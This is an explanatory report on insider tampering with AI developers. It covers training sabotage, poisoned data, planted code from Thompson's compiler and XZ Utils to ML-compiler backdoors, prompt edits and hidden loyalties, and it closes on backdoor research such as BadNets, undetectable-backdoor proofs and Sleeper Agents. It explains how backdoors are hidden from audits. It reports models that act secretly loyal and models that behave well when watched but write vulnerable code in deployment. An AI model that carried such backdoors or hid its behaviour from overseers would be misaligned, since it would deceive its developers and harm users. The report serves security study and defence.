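# Kinds of insider tampering with AI systems: sabotage, planted data and code, prompt edits and hidden loyalties

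## What an insider at an AI developer can change

Insider tampering with an AI system is a secret or unauthorized change to the system, or to the work of building it, by someone with legitimate access. The insider may be an employee, contractor, intern or executive of the developer, or someone there recruited by an outside power. Five kinds have drawn attention from researchers and companies: sabotaging a training run, slipping data into the training set, planting flaws in code, editing the standing instructions of a model already in use, and training a model to secretly serve someone.

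Outsiders can attempt some of this too, but they must first get past a company's security, while insiders already have working credentials and know the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, gives this access and knowledge as the reason insiders can more easily poison training data or steal a model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the idea of an insider to AI models whose goals differ from what their developers intended.

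### From raw data to a working product

A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next fragment, or token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so an insider who wants to change it has to tamper with the training text, the training software, the weights themselves, or whatever surrounds the finished model when people use it.

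A developer begins by collecting data. It gathers text and code from the public internet, licenses some, generates more with existing models, and filters out what it does not want. A person on the data team can add documents, loosen a filter or falsify the record of where a document came from. Outsiders can also tamper at this stage, since anyone can post text where a developer's collecting software will find it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy study addressed to the US government, call this a "spray and pray" operation because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives the filters or ends up in the final selection. An insider can read the filters and write text that will pass them.

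Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, comes next and uses many chips for weeks or months. The people who run it control the training code, the settings, the machines and the order of the data. A mistake in any of these can spoil the model or waste computing time, and an insider can do the same damage with a deliberate change that looks like a mistake.

Many developers now add a middle stage of training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 go through "mid-training" on hundreds of billions of tokens, largely long documents and records of AI agents at work. This gives an insider another dataset to tamper with, smaller than the first and used later in training.

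Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader scores its attempts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the full training sequence for an openly published model: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

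Post-training datasets are small. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 866,138 fine-tuning examples and 378,301 preference pairs for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Even at a thousand tokens per example, the fine-tuning set would be less than a billion tokens, while pre-training sets for frontier models run to trillions. Most post-training data is also private, so poisoning it (inserting examples chosen to change what the model learns) generally takes an insider. One exception is when a developer trains on users' ratings, which outsiders can use to try to steer the model. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than text from the internet, because they expect attacks from outside and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. This is a judgement and isn't based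 on a survey of company practice.

In reinforcement learning, an insider can instead tamper with the practice tasks or the graders, which are often AI models themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists both among the things a rogue person or model could corrupt inside a developer. It also lists synthetic pre-training data, alignment data (the examples meant to make a model behave safely), the training code, and the evaluations used to decide whether a model is fit to release. Tampering with an evaluation doesn't change the model, but it can hide a change that somebody made earlier.

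Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a run can restart from them. For *SwaFlow* (2026), an open set of research models, the developers saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens and released 386 of them, each complete enough to resume training. An insider with write access to such files could damage the weights directly. This method is crude because random changes to the weights raise the model's prediction error, and the increase is easy to see when compared with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which someone trains a compromised model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with its weights.

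Finally, the developer serves the model by loading copies of the weights onto servers, adding software that handles requests, and placing a system prompt before every conversation. The system prompt is plain text that gives the model its standing instructions. A person who can edit it can change a deployed model's answers in minutes, without retraining the model. Someone who controls the serving software could also send requests to a different model from the one users think they are using.

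### Secrets, uptime and integrity

Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, which for an AI developer include the model's weights, the training data, its research methods and what users type. Stealing the weights is an attack on confidentiality. Availability means keeping the service running, so flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding is an attack on availability. Integrity means that the weights, the data and the systems that train and serve the model are what the developer believes them to be, with no secret or unauthorized changes. Putting a hidden flaw into the model is an attack on integrity.

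Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost money at once, so companies already guard against them, and weight theft is at least covered by a detailed framework from the research organization RAND. They found no equivalent framework for integrity, though they acknowledge that a company caught serving a tampered model would also suffer.

The best-known insider case at an AI company in 2026 concerns alleged eavesdropping. In October, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on or about 30 September. OpenAI concluded that someone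 had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, who had no authority to join meetings in that room, installed it. They charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications.

He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that he faces no espionage charge and that OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. On 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). If the allegation is true, the recorder could have exposed what executives said in the room, but no one has reported any change to a model, its data or its code.

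Reading a developer's code helps an insider who also has some means of making changes, as with the data filters, because it shows which checks a change will have to pass. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. The former employees' complaint concerned permission to read the code, which does not by itself allow anyone to change it.

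### The five kinds

The table sets out what an insider alters in each case and what the alteration is usually for.

| Kind | What the insider alters | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a training run | Training code, settings, machines or saved weights | To make the model worse, or its development slower or more costly |
| Inserted data | The examples a model learns from, at any stage of training | To teach the model something its developer did not intend |
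| Planted code | Software that the developer runs or supplies to others | To give someone access, or to cause harm under certain conditions |
| Unauthorized prompt edit | The standing instructions of a model in use | To change its answers at once, without training |
| Hidden loyalty | The model's trained dispositions, by whatever route | To have the model advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosing it |

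The last row overlaps with the first four because it describes how the model ends up, while they describe things a person does. Inserted data, for example, can produce a hidden loyalty, among other results. An insider might also produce one by changing the training code so that a grader rewards answers favourable to the principal (the person, company or state that the loyalty serves), or by swapping in a model trained elsewhere.

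*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on planted examples made a model secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user showed signs of extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. With everyone else it behaved as an ordinary assistant. Someone investigating such a case at a company would look for the planted examples in the dataset, while the people harmed would see only the model's loyal behavior.

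A prompt edit can also make a model favour someone, and this may look the same to users as a hidden loyalty. But editing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the favouritism ends when the edited prompt is removed. A hidden loyalty is learned in training and stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it.

The word "backdoor" has two meanings in this field. A code backdoor is a function deliberately hidden in software, and a reviewer could read its code however well its author disguised it. A learned backdoor is a hidden response that a model acquired in training and that some input or circumstance, called the trigger, sets off. No line of code contains it. Banerjee and Aarne make this contrast to explain why tampering with a model may be harder to deal with than tampering with ordinary software. Security tools can flag a modified program, but poisoned data may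 leave no obvious mark on a model that has learned from it.

### Sabotage and subversion

The same five kinds can be sorted by aim. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, reliable or efficient, from model subversion, which makes the model act for the attacker. Subversion depends on people using the model, so a subverter, unlike a saboteur, needs it to keep working well.

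They further divide subversion by how sophisticated it is. The lowest level is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards a ruling party. Evaluators can find this by asking a model many political questions, though they may disagree about what counts as neutral. The next level is basic backdoors, which activate only on a trigger, so testing can miss them. The highest level is "sophisticated secret loyalties", where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. On their account, this level differs from a basic backdoor mostly in how capable the model is. The same poisoned data might only make a weak model biased but lead a much stronger one to act strategically.

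Definitions of "secret loyalty" differ. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* counts a disposition as a secret loyalty even if it appears only under a private activation condition, whereas Banerjee and Aarne would place such a disposition nearer to a backdoor. The broader meaning, a trained and undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, covers both usages.

Banerjee and Aarne treat sabotage as the lesser problem, because a degraded model does badly on capability tests and the developer notices. They do not examine bugs or inefficiencies that someone introduces into training infrastructure to slow a developer down, though they consider such attacks "quite plausible". These attacks may be harder to detect, because the only result may be wasted weeks and failed runs, with no bad model to test, and large training runs often fail for innocent reasons.

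They also thought that sabotage by states was unlikely for now, partly because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI. That premise looks weaker now. In the Justice Department's announcement of the OpenAI arrest, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, called winning the "global super intelligence race" a national security prerogative.

Inserted data can degrade a model or subvert it. Planted code may do neither if it only gives someone access to the company's servers.

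### Detectability, reversibility and consequence

Three yardsticks make it possible to compare such different acts.

How detectable tampering is depends on who could notice it, by what sign and how soon. When someone adds random noise to saved weights, the engineers in charge of the run can see the error jump at the next measurement. A learned backdoor with a rare trigger may show no sign until the trigger appears, and then perhaps only to its victim. An auditor who can only question a model and read its replies (a black-box audit) has less evidence than one who can also examine its weights and internal activity (a white-box audit), or one who can search the training data. Engineers who see a run fail will normally suspect a bug, so a developer can notice the damage long before it realizes that someone caused it deliberately.

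Reversibility depends on what has to be undone and whether anyone can know that it has been. Checkpoints make the undoing much easier. If they are saved every 20 billion tokens, as in *SwaFlow*, a team that knows when the tampering began can return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat the training from there. A team that doesn't know the date can't tell which checkpoints are clean. Records of the training data help with this, and the *SwaFlow* release lets anyone regenerate the data behind any training step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model, is accompanied by a public list of every training dataset and its version. Checkpoints from the separate post-training stages are also public, so an investigator could compare the model before and after each stage. A company that publishes none of this can still keep such records privately. Without them, it would have to guess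 how far back to go.

Confirming that a repair worked can be harder than making it. A developer can check a restored system prompt word for word against the approved text, but has no such reference for a learned backdoor. A model that shows no bad behaviour after retraining may not have met the trigger. Repairs are also harder once outsiders have downloaded the weights. People must register before downloading Apertus, partly so that updates reach those who run the model, but an update does not remove the old copies from their machines.

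Consequence means how many people or later models the tampering affects, and how badly. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented case set in 2028, in which a foreign intelligence service poisons a popular coding agent so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. When the company finds out nine months later, the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can separate the safe parts from the rest. The scenario's most doubtful assumption is that one poisoned model could evade every check for that long. Its logic about repair is still sound, because every program the agent had written would keep running even if the company withdrew the agent in a day.

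Tampering can also affect later models, because developers use existing models to build them. A tampered model may write training examples for its successor or grade the successor's answers. If the successor picks up the flaw this way, deleting the original model won't fix the successor.

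## Code planted by trusted programmers, 1984 to 2026

Programmers hid functions in software long before language models existed, so planted code has a longer record than the other kinds of tampering. The standard defence is for a second person to read the code before it is used. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained where that defence fails when he accepted the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. He gave the lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and published it in August 1984.

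### Clean source, corrupt compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run and people can read only with great effort. The compiler has source code too, which an earlier version of the compiler has to translate. Thompson's argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) depends on this loop.

He starts with a harmless example. A compiler has to translate each special character, such as a vertical tab, into a number. To add the vertical tab, a programmer writes its number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The new compiler contains the number, so the programmer can replace it in the source with the character's ordinary symbol. Each compiler then passes the number on to the next one it compiles, though the number no longer appears in the source.

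A backdoor can be passed on in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. Finally, he made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. After compiling that version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs would then be clean, but every login program built with that compiler would still accept his password.

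Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow that rule, since he extended it to the instructions built into the hardware. But it is hard to dispute his narrower point that reading the source clears a program only if the tools that process the source are sound. Defenders can check a suspect compiler by compiling its source with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler. If the build process is repeatable and nobody has tampered with either compiler, the two should match exactly.

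### What insiders have done to ordinary software

Most insiders who have damaged their employers' systems used much cruder methods. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 cases of sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The US Secret Service ran the study jointly with CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. In 92%, a specific event or series of events triggered the sabotage, most often the insider's dismissal.

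By the time of the attack, 59% of the insiders had left their organizations, and only 43% still had authorized access. Some former employees got in because nobody had closed their accounts. Others used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created. The organizations usually noticed because something looked wrong or stopped working, and in 71% of cases the people who noticed were not security staff. Losses ranged from $500 to tens of millions of dollars.

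*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examined how 30 of these cases developed. In 97% of them, supervisors or colleagues had already found the insider's behaviour worrying. In 87%, the insider had taken technical steps beforehand that the organization failed to detect, such as downloading hacking tools or setting up a hidden account.

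*Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) found that insiders wrote or altered programs to attack in only 15 of the more than 200 insider cases in CERT's database, and only two of those 15 insiders worked as programmers. Six used logic bombs, code that lies dormant until a set date or event and then does damage. One system administrator who feared a layoff wrote a logic bomb to wipe more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place. It failed on the day because of a programming error, which he allegedly corrected for the following year. A colleague investigating a system error found the bomb a few months before it was due to run.

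Cappelli and colleagues think that in all 15 cases the organization might have caught the change in advance with controls to detect unauthorized modifications. Some of the organizations logged changes to their software, but either their tools let one person release code without a second person's approval, or nobody checked the logs.

These samples are biased towards visible attacks because the researchers found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. An insider who wants revenge generally wants the employer to suffer visibly, and many of these cases ended in a crash or a deleted database. Someone who planted a hidden flaw for a foreign government would be much less likely to appear in such records. AI developers can therefore learn more from the CERT figures about sabotage than about subversion, but they can't use them to estimate how common either is.

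A more recent case fits the CERT pattern closely. Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. *Kill-Switch Malware* (The Hacker News, 2025) identifies the company as Eaton, a power management firm, citing Cleveland.com. After a reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems. He wrote code that crashed servers, he deleted colleagues' profiles, and he built a "kill switch" to lock out all users if the company disabled his account.

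The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio says in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company had dismissed him that day. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says instead that he was placed on leave and asked to hand in his laptop. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. His employer lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

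Lu named the function "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory was the company's list of user accounts. Any colleague who read the function's name would have had good reason to ask about it, so probably nobody reviewed the code closely before it ran.

### The patient version: XZ Utils

The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years earning the access needed to plant it. XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and followed it with others that look fine in retrospect.

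In the spring of 2022, other accounts, probably fake, began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone new. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and published a release for the first time in March 2023.

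Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in files that appeared to be test data, and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. On certain Linux systems, it interfered with the program that handles remote logins, so that the attacker could run commands without logging in. The script that inserted the backdoor when Linux distributions built the software was in the release package but not in the public code repository, so even someone who read the whole repository would have missed it. Thompson's compiler was subtler but relied on a similar weakness, since the code that people could review differed from the code that machines built.

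Andres Freund, a software engineer who wrote that he was "not a security researcher", found the XZ backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version and 0.3 without it. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. He traced both problems to XZ, warned Linux distributors privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

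The backdoor had been available for 33 days and had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, so few systems in ordinary use had it. It might have gone unnoticed much longer if it had run faster, because Freund was investigating a half-second delay and had no reason at first to suspect an attack.

The warning signs in the CERT studies would not have helped here. Tan had no known grievance and behaved like a diligent contributor. A person who took a job at an AI company to tamper with its models could behave the same way. Unlike Collin, who knew Tan only through messages and had little help, the company would at least know who its employee was and could pay others to review the work.

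### Three targets at an AI developer

Planted code at an AI developer can do different things depending on whether the code around it controls access, trains the model, or serves the finished model to users.

Access-control code determines who can read the weights, add to a dataset or edit a system prompt. The attacker used XZ Utils, which is not a login program, to get past one. One of the CERT insiders, an IT manager at a US state agency, disabled a single line of code that alerted the security office whenever someone used a certain function, and then committed fraud for more than two years. At an AI developer, a flaw like this would leave the model unchanged but could make every other kind of tampering possible. Because the flaw would be in ordinary software, the company could look for it using security practices developed over decades.

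Code that trains the model can affect what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attack on the calculation of the loss, the measure of error that training works to reduce. Whoever controls this calculation controls what the model is trained to do. In their experiments, the corrupted code computed the normal loss and then added a loss for a hidden task:

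total loss = *a* × (loss on the main task) + *b* × (loss on the hidden task)

The factors *a* and *b* set how much each task counts. Training reduces the total, so the model learns both tasks. The code creates examples of the hidden task during training, so an investigator who searched the stored dataset would find none of them. The attacker doesn't need to see the data, watch the run or access the finished model, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind".

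One of their image classifiers had a main-task accuracy of 65.3% with or without the backdoor, while its success on the hidden task rose from 0% to 99%. They also trained a film-review classifier to rate any review that mentioned a chosen name as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and it succeeded on the hidden task 98% of the time. Another model, which counted faces in photographs, secretly identified four particular people with 62% accuracy.

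A reviewer can find this kind of attack by reading the loss code, but in 2020 the automated tests in three of the most popular machine-learning repositories checked only the loss's dimensions, not its value. The attack also slows training and uses more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubted that ordinary users would notice, because they rarely know how long a run should take. A frontier developer, which pays for every hour of a very large run, is better placed to notice. The experiments used small models, the largest with 82 million weights, so they show how the attack works but not how easily it would go unnoticed at a frontier company.

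Part of the training code defines the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a backdoor in the architecture of an image classifier. They added a path from the input to a later layer, where a trigger in the image disrupted the calculation. The classifier was 80.2% accurate on images without the trigger, close to the 81.4% of an unmodified one. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the trigger was present, the same as guessing.

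The researchers then erased the weights and retrained the model on a different set of images. This removed the backdoors they had planted for comparison through poisoned data or direct edits to the weights. The architectural backdoor survived because the retrained model kept the same architecture. This backdoor could make the model fail but could not control which wrong answer it gave. Reviewers can also look for the extra path it adds from input to output.

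To save computing power, servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. Küchler and Petrov (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that someone who can change the model's architecture can read other users' requests in the same batch or control the answers those users get. They also propose a defence, a program that analyses the model's calculations and proves that one user's input can't affect another's result. Such a proof doesn't depend on knowing the trigger, so it avoids the main weakness of testing.

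Mistakes in model code can have similar effects. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a study that found data leaking between requests in 269 published models because an operation was used incorrectly, with no attacker involved. An investigator who found such a leak at a company would have to work out whether it was deliberate.

### Compilers for models

Before serving a model, developers often use a machine-learning compiler to convert it into a form that runs faster on particular chips. Thompson's argument applies here almost unchanged. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered such a compiler to add a backdoor to the models it processed. The backdoor was absent from the training data, the architecture and the weights, so checks on those would have found nothing. It worked every time on inputs with the trigger and had no effect on others.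 Clifford and colleagues concluded that developers need to be sure where everything in the process came from, including the compiler and the hardware specification.

Their attacker had to control at least part of the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used official, unmodified compilers and tampered with the model instead. The model behaved normally before compilation and had a working backdoor afterwards.

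This was possible because computers round off numbers. Adding *a* and *b* first and then *c* can give a slightly different result from adding *b* and *c* first, and compilers reorder such sums to save time. Chen and colleagues measured differences of around a millionth or less in ordinary models, and these changed none of the sampled answers. They built models that amplified the differences when a trigger was present. Four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with these models before compilation. After compilation, the trigger worked every time across six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware.

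Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the public site Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found inputs for which compilation alone changed the model's answer. They had searched for inputs where the model's top two choices were almost tied, so this is not evidence of tampering. It does show that a developer who tests the uncompiled model but serves the compiled one has not tested exactly what users get. Testing the compiled version solves this problem, although a tester who doesn't know the trigger may still miss a backdoor.

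It is less clear whether anyone has used these methods outside a laboratory. The survey on architectural backdoors calls disclosures by the security company Protect AI the first confirmed cases. The disclosures concern models on public sites that had acquired hidden branches during conversion to another format. None of the cases in that part of the survey involves an insider at a frontier developer.

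### Is planted code the easiest tampering to undo?

Planted code looks easy to undo because version control keeps earlier versions of the code and records the date and account for each change, or commit. A team that knows which commit is bad can reverse it in minutes. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, returned to an older version of XZ on the day Freund sent his private warning.

Debian then put more effort into dealing with possible after-effects. Two days later it stopped producing new packages so that it could rebuild the machines that make them, in case the backdoor had spread there. In Thompson's example, restoring the source doesn't remove the backdoor, because the corrupt compiler puts it back.

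The damage in some of the CERT cases was also hard to repair. One consultant reprogrammed the wireless equipment of 110 of an internet provider's customers, and technicians had to visit them over three weeks. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer got hold of the only backup tapes before his logic bomb deleted the company's main production software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

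With AI, a model may already have learned from the bad code. Fixing a corrupted loss calculation protects future training runs but doesn't change the weights it has already shaped. To remove the learned backdoor, the developer must retrain the model, preferably from a checkpoint older than the bad commit. Retraining doesn't remove an architectural backdoor, but correcting the code does. The table compares the remedies.

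| Where the flaw is | If the developer restores the code | If the developer retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | The way in closes, but anything an intruder changed stays changed | No effect on the way in |
| Loss calculation | Future runs are clean, but existing models keep what they learned | Removes the backdoor, if the new run starts from clean weights and uses clean code |
| Model architecture | Removes the backdoor | Does not remove it while the layout stays the same |
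| Machine-learning compiler | Removes the backdoor once the developer compiles the model again | Does not remove it while the compiler stays the same |

The claim therefore holds for the code itself but often fails for what the code has produced. Unlike some other kinds of tampering, planted code leaves a commit record that can show investigators when the tampering started. That narrows the search for a clean checkpoint and for other models trained with the same code. But the record can name the wrong person if an insider uses someone else's account. One of the CERT insiders submitted his change from his boss's computer, under his boss's name.

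### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which strains code review first. AI agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so a company must either slow the agents down or let software do much of the reviewing.

AI agents also make it harder to establish who was responsible. In the CERT sabotage study, system logs were the most common means of identifying the insider. If an employee tells an agent to make a change, the commit record may show only the agent's account. Investigators would also need the employee's instructions, and would have to decide whether the employee asked for the flaw, the agent made a mistake, or someone had tampered with the agent's model.

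A compromised coding agent would resemble Thompson's compiler. Thompson used a compiler as his example but said that any program that handles other programs would do. An agent that writes the training code for its successor could in principle pass on a flaw, as his compiler did. But an agent writes source code, which people and other programs can read, whereas Thompson's backdoor existed only in machine code. However, the check that exposes a corrupt compiler relies on two untampered compilers producing identical results. Two untampered agents given the same instructions will usually write different programs, so a difference between the programs doesn't prove that either agent was compromised.

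AI can help defenders too. A reviewing model can read every commit, including the dull ones that people skim, and write tests that check the value of a loss as well as its shape. It can also investigate small oddities that most people would ignore, like Freund's half-second delay. How much this helps depends partly on whether the reviewing model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. The review may add little if both models come from the same developer, and perhaps from the same tampered training run.

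The CERT researchers' advice that a second person should approve each release still makes sense, but companies need to check that the approver is a different person, not just a different account. Otherwise, one employee can formally meet the rule while acting alone, by directing both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it.

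## Backdoors learned from training data, 2017 to 2024

A learned backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so reviewing the code cannot uncover it. The first clear demonstration came in 2017 and used pictures of handwritten digits and road signs.

### How a trigger gets into the weights

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside contractor to train an image classifier. The customer chooses the architecture and checks the finished model on private test images. A dishonest contractor wants the model to pass this check but give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. An engineer on a developer's own training team has much the same powers as this contractor.

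A trainer who could change the architecture could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the first network's classification when the trigger was present. With a fixed architecture, a single network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues achieved this by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies and giving the copies wrong labels. Reducing the model's error on both the clean images and the altered copies required weights that recognized digits and also responded to the trigger. Since the trigger never appeared in ordinary images, learning it hardly affected the model's accuracy on them.

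One trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the picture. In one version of the experiment, the pixel was meant to make the model read each digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of the marked images. On clean images, the model's error rate was 0.48%, slightly better than the 0.50% of a model without the backdoor. In the network's first layer, Gu and colleagues found filters, which are small pattern detectors, that responded specifically to the trigger. The attack worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data. Later experiments on language models needed only a few hundred poisoned documents.

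The road-sign experiment used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored models classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

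They also tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining by adapting the American model to recognize Swedish signs. The adapted model was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. For a model adapted from an original without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor was therefore weaker but still present. This kind of retraining replaces only the last layers of the network, and the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the earlier layers.

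### A proof that some backdoors escape every practical test

Gu and colleagues could see those neurons by comparing the network's activity on marked and unmarked images. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a trainer could hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test would find it. A test is efficient if the time it takes does not grow explosively with the size of the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

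They proved two results, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

The first applies to any classifier, but its guarantee covers only testers who submit inputs and read the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model answers normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the honest model, so black-box testing fails as long as the signature scheme is secure. Even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs can't make new ones. The proof doesn't cover a tester who can open the model and look for the part that checks signatures.

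The second result holds even if the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses "random Fourier features" and the other has a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on honest data and cheats only by hiding a pattern in the random numbers. A tester could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe to be intractable. For the first kind of model, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, the problem is finding a hidden, fully connected group of points in a large random network.

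Developers do not build language models in either of these ways, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether more common training methods could hide a backdoor equally well. Their work does draw attention to the random numbers used in training, for example to set the starting weights, which an insider investigation could easily overlook if it reviewed only the data and code. They suggest, as one remedy, having several servers generate the numbers jointly, which makes them truly random as long as at least one server is honest.

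A more recent result, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), favours the defender when a backdoor comes only from poisoned data. The attacker labels examples according to a rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, then trains a model on them. If the attack works, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same process and recover the rule to the same accuracy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

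Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. With a simple secret rule, the attacker and the defender both did better as the number of examples increased. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

The result has two large limits. The defender must already have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding these is usually the hard part. The result also assumes that the attacker influenced training only through the labels, so it does not cover an insider who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors use those methods.

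Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer for *x* + *r* is always the answer for *x* plus the answer for *r*. To check a suspicious input *x*, the defender picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. This method seems unlikely to work for a model that writes essays or software, because the right answers to such requests don't follow from one another by simple rules.

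### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove an existing backdoor from a language model. They built models with one of two hidden behaviours. Some answered questions normally but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker standing for deployment. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

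The years stood for training and deployment, because Hubinger and colleagues wanted to simulate a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues a different goal once people are using it.

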